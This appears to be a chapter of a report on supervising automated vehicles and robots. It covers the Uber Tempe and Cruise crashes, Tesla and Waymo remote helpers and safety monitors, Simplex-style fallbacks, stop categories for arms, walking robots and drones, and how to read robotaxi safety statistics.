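On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 mph with one operator aboard. The operator's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

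| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Finds an object partly in the lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about one second before impact |
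| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software discarded the woman's earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. During that second, either the software was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

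This left the operator with a task that hardly anyone could do. Even with an alert, drivers in the 1,143 real takeovers took an average of 1.14 seconds to respond. Bainbridge had written that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the system if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off during automated driving, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

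An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash as well. The NTSB estimated that one would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, found that drivers took longer to notice pedestrians approaching from the left at night than by day. The woman in Tempe came from the left at night, but investigators who visited the site found the street lighting good enough to see her.

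The operator was streaming a television show on a phone. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the phone, including 23 glances in about the last three minutes. The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes earlier. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the whole fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

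The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, which had led to inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and no effective measures against complacency. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it had reason to know that the problem wasn't limited to one operator.

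### Crashes with a monitor aboard Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, accompanied by safety monitors. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) based its count on Tesla's reports to federal regulators. Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet had driven about 700,000 paid miles, which works out to about one crash per 50,000 miles. Fortune concluded that human drivers were four times safer by Tesla's own measure.

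That comparison is rough, because the count can include crashes that no monitor could have prevented. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two later crashes of Tesla robotaxis without monitors. In both, another driver hit the stopped car, so a monitor would have made little difference.

*Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote driver hit a fence and a barricade. These crashes are more informative about supervision because each car also had a monitor behind the wheel who might have braked. Neither crash involved a long period of boredom. A monitor who has just handed control to a colleague may assume that the colleague can see the kerb, so having two supervisors can help less than expected unless the company specifies who must stop the car.

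Where the monitor sits also affects how they can intervene. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* reports that Tesla moved the monitor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat when it launched the service. Someone sitting there cannot use the pedals, so the last stage of an intervention takes longer or is limited to stopping the car by other means.

Electrek also notes that the monitors had prevented an unknown number of crashes. Measuring how well they did their job would require Tesla to publish how many dangerous errors the cars made and how many the monitors caught. Crash reports include only the errors that ended in a collision.

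### Cameras, breaks, practice and second monitors

A driver camera can detect where people are looking, but not whether they are thinking about the road. It also has to tolerate short glances away. Nkusi and colleagues used a five-second limit, so a car moving at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres before the first warning. In Tempe, the operator's last glance away lasted about five seconds, so with that limit the warning would have come just as the operator looked up, too late to help.

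But a camera would have given earlier warnings. The operator's 26.5-second glance was far over the limit for a single glance, and the operator looked away 34 percent of the time, or about 10 seconds in every 30, which is roughly the cumulative limit. If Uber had sent such warnings to a supervisor, someone could have ended the trip. After the crash, Uber introduced a camera that sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report when the operator looks away for several seconds.

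Before the crash, Uber required operators to take a break after at most 4.5 hours of continuous driving. Afterwards, it limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. The companies that answered Senator Markey gave rules for their remote helpers, who mostly respond to requests and so don't have to sustain their attention as much as a monitor does.

| Company | Length of shift | Breaks and other limits |
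|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and other breaks away from the workstation; three or four days on, then four or three off |
| May Mobility | 7 hours 45 minutes | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two breaks of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch; at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | About 9 hours | Helpers can log out for a break when tired |

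Nuro and Zoox described their precautions only in general terms. Aurora's helpers can also report fatigue without fear of punishment, according to Interiano. Tesla uses software to detect inattention, and if its three breaks are evenly spaced, each stretch of work lasts almost two hours. Every known interval is much longer than Bainbridge's half hour, so none of these rules would suit someone who had to watch an uneventful video feed.

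Shorter shifts also don't prevent deliberate distraction. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, so Uber's new limits would not have required a break by then.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

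Companies could also plant test events, such as a recorded failure in a remote monitor's video feed. This would be one of the few ways to measure how often monitors catch errors. If a monitor caught 90 of 100 planted events, the true catch rate for similar events would probably be between about 82 and 95 percent. The company would have to ensure that the monitor's response to a planted event could not affect a real robot.

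Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Results from Nkusi and colleagues in Munich suggest that some loss of trust can be useful. But their participants experienced limits they had been told about, so the studies do not show that secret tests would have the same effect. Monitors might also learn to recognise the tests, or respond to them well because they know tests are frequent.

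A second person in the car can spot hazards, take the notes that would otherwise draw the driver's eyes from the road, and make it harder for the driver to watch television unnoticed. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by cutting its crews to one person, and Uber restored the second person when it resumed testing. That conclusion is an investigator's judgement about one company, not a measured reduction in crashes. Two monitors can also fail together, because a car's long record of good driving may make both of them relax.

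People monitoring a car can detect some errors earlier if they can see what it is about to do. *From Awareness to Intent* cites evidence that projecting the planned path on the windscreen improves responses to silent failures. In Tempe, a display showing that the car planned to continue straight into a crossing pedestrian might have helped, but only if the operator had been looking at the display or the road.

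### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that people who monitor automated systems can become a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human similarly absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even when that person had little control over what happened.

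The aftermath in Tempe partly fits this. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Yet engineers had chosen the one-second delay, and managers had removed the second operator and left the videos unwatched. The operator was still partly at fault, since someone watching the road would probably have had time to act. Elish's argument is strongest as a claim about shared blame: even when the operator is at fault, a company should share the blame if it knows that people watch reliable machines badly and its safety plan still depends on one person watching well. A remote helper who gives a wrong answer, as in Austin, could end up in a similar position to the Tempe operator.

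George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, examined the same mismatch in ordinary partly automated cars, whose drivers remain legally responsible while doing less of the driving. They asked 24 people to overtake traffic in a simulator at 50 kilometres per hour. In every automated trial, the car would have hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. Drivers whose steering conflicted more with the automation tended to feel less understood by the car. They commented that they disliked a car that resisted their steering and preferred gentle guidance that matched what they meant to do. The sample was small and young, but the results support the rule that a company should make taking over easy for anyone it holds responsible for doing so.

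### Whether monitors have made testing safer

Defenders of road testing reply that monitors sometimes fail but have prevented many crashes. The quick takeovers in the 1,143 real cases support this, since they show that people in real cars can respond fast, at least when they know they have to. Uber's earlier record offers weaker support. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two. In one of those two, the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and struck a parked car.

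The best federal data are in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026), which analysed reported crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 for NHTSA, including 1,437 involving cars and other light vehicles. The share with no safety driver aboard rose from 5 percent in 2021 to 89 percent in 2025. The increase doesn't show that removing the drivers caused crashes, because driverless cars also covered many more miles, and the analysis gives no mileage for either group.

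In sideswipes between an automated vehicle and another vehicle travelling in the same direction, the automated vehicle struck the other in 8 of the 24 crashes where a safety driver had deliberately taken over shortly before, compared with only 9 of the 272 where the automation was still engaged. Some drivers may have turned a manageable situation into a crash by taking over badly. But drivers also take over when a crash already looks likely, so these 24 cases were probably more dangerous from the start. The data also leave out every takeover that prevented a crash.

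Espeland makes no safety claims, and the figures are not enough to answer the question. Companies could get closer to an answer by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what the car would have done if the monitor had not acted. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash. It reran the crash with newer software and found that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

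## Falling back safely when help is late or wrong

A remote helper may answer too late or give the wrong answer, and a safety monitor may miss an error. The robot then needs a fallback it can carry out by itself. Engineers try to keep this fallback simple enough to check thoroughly. They also have to make sure it starts early enough and suits the situation.

### The Simplex arrangement

Many fallbacks follow a design called *Simplex*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It lets a robot use a capable but unverified program most of the time:

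1. The main controller, which may be a learned policy, proposes the next movement.
2. A monitor measures the robot's situation, such as its speed and its distance from people.
3. A switching rule determines whether the main controller may keep control until the next check.
4. If not, a simple backup controller takes over, for example by braking in a straight line.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a backup flight controller based on the older 747's. A safety filter corrects individual commands, whereas Simplex replaces the whole controller. If the monitor, the rule and the backup all work, the robot stays safe whatever the main controller outputs, so engineers don't have to verify the neural network.

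The switch has to come while the backup can still succeed. Consider a warehouse robot with a top speed *v* of 2 metres per second, brakes that slow it at a rate *a* of 2 metres per second squared, and a delay *t* of 0.2 seconds before they act. Its stopping distance is:

*vt* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres

If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so it has to switch when a person standing in its path is still 1.6 metres away. If the person is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has to switch at about 3.4 metres. A robot that switched at 1 metre would hit even the standing person at about 1.3 metres per second, although its brakes worked perfectly.

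The switching rule lets the main controller continue only if the backup could still prevent harm at the next check, whatever the main controller does until then. Engineers also need a rule for switching back, and they usually require a larger distance for it so that the robot doesn't alternate rapidly between the two controllers.

The same calculation sets a deadline for human help. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second requests help with a blocked lane 100 metres ahead. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a half-second delay, it needs about 22 metres to stop. The helper therefore has 7.8 seconds to answer before the car has to brake. Waymo's helpers take seconds to answer on average, so some answers could miss such a deadline.

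Simplex gives less protection against a wrong answer than against a late one. A monitor that measured only the distance to obstacles would not have kept the Waymo car in Austin from passing the school bus.

### What a machine-checked monitor proves

Even a simple monitor can contain programming errors. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The proofs are about the same program that runs, so no programmer has to translate a verified design into working code and risk introducing errors.

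The monitor receives the distance between robot and person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether a person is present, and whether there is an emergency signal. It uses these to select one of four risk levels, each with its own action.

| Risk level | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Person far away, speed and force normal | Continue |
| Warning | Person inside the warning distance, or robot too fast | Slow down |
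| Danger | Person inside the stopping distance, or too much force | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

Rashid proved that the monitor never selects an action its safety policy forbids, always selects the least restrictive action the policy permits, and lets the robot continue at full speed only when the risk level is "safe". These results hold for every possible input, which testing could not establish.

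The proofs also hold for every choice of thresholds, including bad ones. An engineer could set the stopping distance to one centimetre, and the proofs would remain valid even though the robot would run into people. They also take the sensor readings as given. If a camera misses someone and reports that nobody is present, the monitor can select "continue" and still behave as proved. The monitor assesses each moment separately, so a person two metres away gets the same risk level whether they are standing still or running towards the robot.

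Rashid tested the monitor on seven written scenarios and has not yet connected it to a physical robot or live sensors. The proofs rule out mistakes in the decision logic, but they do not establish that the robot will stop in time, which depends on the thresholds, the sensors and the brakes.

The policy also permits an emergency stop at every risk level, on the assumption that a more drastic stop is always at least as safe as a milder one. That assumption is reasonable for many factory arms but not for every robot.

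### What vehicles do when the connection fails

For road vehicles, the goal of the fallback is usually a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the industry's standard definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest available, and a car stopped on a railway crossing could count as stable even though a train might hit it.

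Five of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey described what their vehicles do without a helper or a connection.

| Company | Stated fallback |
|---|---|
| Aurora | If no helper responds, makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway |
| Motional | If the connection fails during a session, moves to a safe position or stays in one, and stops |
| Nuro | If the connection fails completely, comes to a "safe state" |
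| Waymo | Keeps driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over |
| Zoox | Can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection, for example by pulling over |

Aurora makes safe fallback a formal safety requirement. According to Interiano, a helper's failure to respond, for any reason, should not affect the truck's safety. May Mobility and Tesla did not describe their fallbacks. The omission matters more for Tesla, because it is unclear what happens if the connection drops while a helper is driving the car.

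None of the companies published how often these manoeuvres fail or where the vehicles end up. Pulling over also requires an empty space. If a network failure affects a whole district, many vehicles may need a space at the same time.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco seriously injured a woman while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise (2024) published the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation of the incident, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

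At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets against the pedestrian signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody inside. The Nissan's driver fled. The timeline below combines Exponent's analysis with Koopman's reconstruction.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
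| −0.8 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote helpers connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel speeds and begins another stop |
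| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The stop was lucky, because the software was responding to the odd wheel speeds and never identified the person under the car.

Cruise's software selected its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. After a frontal impact like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. But the woman was so low and close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the impact as a side collision, for which its response was to pull over to the outermost lane.

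The car was already in the outermost lane, so this response should have left it where it was, even though the car had misjudged the impact. It presumably moved only because its map had the lane edge in the wrong place. Better pedestrian recognition would not have helped at that stage, because the software already treated any non-vehicle object as a possible person.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for its remote helpers, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. The car waited only a twentieth of a second. The helpers connected quickly, within five seconds, and one later described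 seeing and hearing the impact.

People at Cruise also failed to pass on what they knew. Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, which learned of the crash from a bystander. Cruise's managers and engineers did not widely learn of the dragging until an engineer posted a message about it at 3:45 a.m. Later that day, the company briefed regulators without explaining the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to play them the full video over poor internet connections, and that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

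Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 vehicles and described an update that would have kept the car still. The company estimated that the old software could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, there would be one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

The true rate may have been near the higher end of that range. Cruise had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39 percent at the higher rate and 5 percent at the lower one. But a single crash is weak evidence, and Cruise changed its software during those miles.

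### Robotaxis in the way of emergency crews

Staying still can also cause harm. On 8 July 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

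The letter named no companies or specific incidents (Carrier Management, 2026), so it does not show how common the problem is or which fallbacks were at fault. It required developers to attend meetings about their solutions by the end of the month but set no deadline for fixing the problem. Later in July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026).

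NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which is the engineering term for when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Many fallbacks start only when the software detects a fault, so they offer little protection against this kind of problem. A robotaxi may have working sensors, a good connection and a stable position while it blocks the entrance to a fire station. This poses little risk to its passengers but may put someone waiting for the fire engine in great danger. Stopped Waymos caused this kind of trouble during the San Francisco power outage.

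The regulator requires cars to get out of the way, but the Cruise crash shows that moving can be dangerous. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move so soon after a collision. The two demands are easier to reconcile if the rule depends on what has just happened. After hitting something, a car should stay still until a person or reliable sensors have ruled out someone underneath. If it detects a siren and has hit nothing, it should move aside early, because there may be no gap left to pull into once a fire engine is directly behind it.

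Waymo treats collisions differently. It told Markey that an alert asking a helper to confirm a collision should arrive in about 100 milliseconds, but that its cars are designed to pull over whether or not the helper confirms it. Waymo did not explain in the letter how a car first makes sure that no one is trapped. It may have a reliable method, but after the Cruise crash, outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence of it.

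### Arms, walking robots and drones

How safely a robot can stop also depends on its body.

| Robot | If its power is cut | Usual fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Brakes hold its joints | Stop and hold still |
| Wheeled delivery robot | Stays upright | Stop, preferably off the road |
| Walking robot | May fall | Crouch or sit, then cut the power |
| Drone with rotors | Drops | Land, or fly back first |

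A robot arm can safely hold still unless it has pinned someone against a table, because its brakes would then keep the person trapped. Factories therefore also need a way to move the arm without its motors.

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power, and a category 2 stop leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

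These rules fit a two-legged robot badly, because it needs power even to stand still. If it loses power while upright, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. When a rigid pole 1.7 metres tall tips over, its top hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. A robot of that height could fall on someone sitting 1.5 metres away, even if its arms can't reach that far.

A category 1 stop gives the robot time to crouch or sit down before it loses power. But it can do this only if its balance software, joints and motion sensors still work, and a fault in one of these may be the reason for the stop. Simplex relies on a backup much simpler than the main controller, but a walking robot's backup has to keep the robot balanced, so it may be nearly as complex as the controller it replaces. For now, the safest arrangement is probably to keep people far enough away that the robot can't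 fall on them.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. It was still a working draft in 2025. Designers can use the draft as guidance, but it does not yet give manufacturers and their customers agreed requirements to test a robot against.

A drone has to begin its fallback while it still has enough energy to finish it. Suppose a drone uses 4 percent of its battery per minute and is 3 kilometres from its base. At 10 metres per second, it needs 20 percent to fly back and another 4 percent to land, so turning round at 25 percent leaves 1 percent to spare. If a headwind halves its speed over the ground, it needs 44 percent. A drone that turned round at 25 percent would then have to land on the way, perhaps on a road or in a crowd.

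Cutting the motors is an even worse default. A drone that loses power at 30 metres hits the ground about 2.5 seconds later at 24 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. Cutting them can still be the right choice if the drone is flying out of control towards an airport and the ground below is empty.

### Choosing a fallback by its risk

Cruise had five levels of response to malfunctions, depending on what the car could still do. With the mildest faults, the car finished its shift. With more serious ones, it completed its trip under tighter limits and returned for repair, pulled over, or slowed gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

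This is a sensible way to match a manoeuvre to the car's remaining abilities, but it leaves out the surroundings. A healthy car may need to stay still because someone is underneath it, and a badly damaged one may need to move because a train is coming. Designers therefore have to compare the risks of the available actions in each type of situation. The probabilities in these examples are invented:

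| Situation | Serious injury if the car waits a minute | Serious injury if it moves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, after hitting an unidentified object | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | Stay still |
| Fast road, after running over a piece of tyre | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Move to the shoulder |

In the city, the car should move only if it can keep the chance that moving will hurt someone below 1 in 10,000. When the car has just lost track of a pedestrian, there isn't enough evidence that the risk is that low.

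Slowing down is often the best choice when the robot is uncertain and nothing has happened yet. If the car approaching the blocked lane had been moving at 5 metres per second instead of 10, its helper would have had nearly 19 seconds to answer instead of 7.8. Retreating can help when a person is walking towards the robot, but only if the robot can detect what is behind it. Continuing for a short distance is better when stopping would leave the robot in the middle of a crossing.

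Fallbacks also add risk of their own. Let *m* be the rate of serious injuries from dangers that the monitor misses, *f* the rate at which the fallback starts, and *b* the chance that it seriously injures someone each time. Then:

serious injuries per mile = *m* + *f* × *b*

Suppose *m* is 2 per 100 million miles, the fallback starts once every 5,000 miles, and one fallback in 100,000 causes a serious injury. The total is 2.2 per 100 million miles. An engineer then makes the monitor more sensitive. It catches more dangers, which halves *m*, but the fallback now starts once every 500 miles. The total rises to 3 because the extra stops and manoeuvres do more harm than the added sensitivity prevents.

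To estimate *b*, developers have to test the fallback in the conditions that trigger it, when the sensors may be blocked or the software may have misjudged the scene. Tests on a clear road with a car that has no faults would overstate its safety. After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and running simulations to estimate how often its pullover could go wrong. It could have done similar work beforehand, but only if someone had thought to simulate a person lying low in front of the car. According to Koopman, some Cruise staff still used terms such as "insane hypothetical" to describe the scenario after the crash.

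## What fleet records show, and when supervision can be reduced

Once a fleet is operating, its record can confirm or contradict the risk its developer calculated beforehand. Companies use good records to justify removing the safety monitor from the vehicle or approving a new type of road. The strength of that justification depends on how far the fleet has driven, which harms the record includes and who was helping the robots at the time.

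### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose that deaths occur independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three* in statistics, a fleet that has driven 3 million miles without a death could still have a true death rate as high as one per million miles.

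Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the best-known calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have had to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to 224 million miles. The rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, so the requirement has ranged from roughly 215 to 270 million miles.

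A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test. To have an even chance, it would have to be more than four times as safe. A single death raises the upper limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the required distance from 224 million to about 354 million miles.

Comparing rates of common injuries takes far fewer miles, but the two rates must measure the same thing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a crash count is not an estimate of risk without a defined exposure, such as miles driven. It also matters whether a rate counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. Robotaxi companies report crashed vehicles per mile, because they count every crash that involves one of their cars.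 According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo publishes by far the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts their crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The ranges are calculated with the exact Poisson method Waymo uses for its crash rates, taking the human rate as known.

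| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

In February 2026, Waymo was still citing 90 percent fewer serious crashes over 127 million miles. It later reported 92 percent and then 94 percent, the latter over 220 million miles. These figures don't establish that the cars have become safer, because each includes all the miles from the one before, and a total of three serious crashes would be consistent with both of the last two. The newest figure is also sensitive to missing police reports. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't obtain the report. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction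 from 95 to 91 percent.

For Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes because it had none there. The rule of three gives a more cautious reading:

| City | Miles without a serious crash | Human rate per million miles | Highest rate that fits Waymo's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
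| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The Los Angeles record supports a reduction of at least 70 percent, but the Austin record supports a reduction of only about 16 percent. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15 percent chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash, so the clean record there does not yet show that Waymo is safer.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 7 with pedestrians instead of 93, and 9 with cyclists instead of 65. The reduction was only 48 percent for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. A robotaxi can do less to prevent them when the other driver fails to brake.

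The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 is presumably one of the seven pedestrian cases. According to Waymo, the child came out from behind a tall parked vehicle, the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before contact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human driver would also have been going 17 mph. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same braking from 15 mph would have stopped the car before it reached the child. The car may have reacted better than a person would have, but still been going too fast for a street outside an elementary school. NHTSA and the NTSB have opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

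### Objections to the comparison

Critics often object to the human benchmark because it includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are. It has no crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, since nobody records how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Old cars therefore explain little of the gap. The comparison, which the insurer Swiss Re made with Waymo, doesn't separate out drunk or distracted drivers.

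Waymo also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them are never reported to police. That estimate is national, so it may be wrong for San Francisco or Phoenix. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious crashes or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons less favorable to its cars.

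Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as injury crashes did. Because airbags deploy in a Waymo even when it is empty, this helps answer another objection, that robotaxis have fewer injury crashes because they often drive with nobody inside.

The mix of roads could distort the result as well. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and rates vary within each city. Waymo therefore uses local data and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It publishes the underlying files so others can repeat the calculation. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its five areas gets much snow. Its benchmark leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them.

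Outsiders can check the crashes against reports to federal regulators, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types among crashes that occurred, which does not require mileage. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, the mix of crash types does not show whether the total has fallen, so the comparison can test the pattern in Waymo's results but not the 82 percent figure.

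Waymo acknowledges that its mileage is too small for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it includes them among serious crashes and does not report them separately. It also cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but not about new kinds that only a robot would cause, such as dragging someone while pulling over.

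Waymo's reply to the concern about changing software is weaker. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may come from a different product. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent, that splitting the record would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that it assesses every release before using it. But the fleet covers about four million miles a week, so a release that has run for two weeks has covered only about eight million. Even if it has had no serious crashes, its true rate could be 0.37 per million miles, well above the human rate of 0.21. Showing that it matched the fleet's average of three serious crashes in 271 million miles would take another 271 million miles without one, or about 16 months. The main evidence for any particular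 release is therefore the testing before deployment, and a bad update, such as the one behind the school bus recall, can reach the streets while the fleet's average still looks excellent.

### What the record measures

A fleet record reflects the remote helpers, fallbacks, roadside crews and limits on where and when the robots drive, as well as the robots themselves. Waymo says remote assistance is part of why it has been able to expand safely. Reimer, quoted by Sataua, describes the cars as highly automated, with "a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo's record of 271 million miles therefore does not show how safe its cars would be with half as many helpers.

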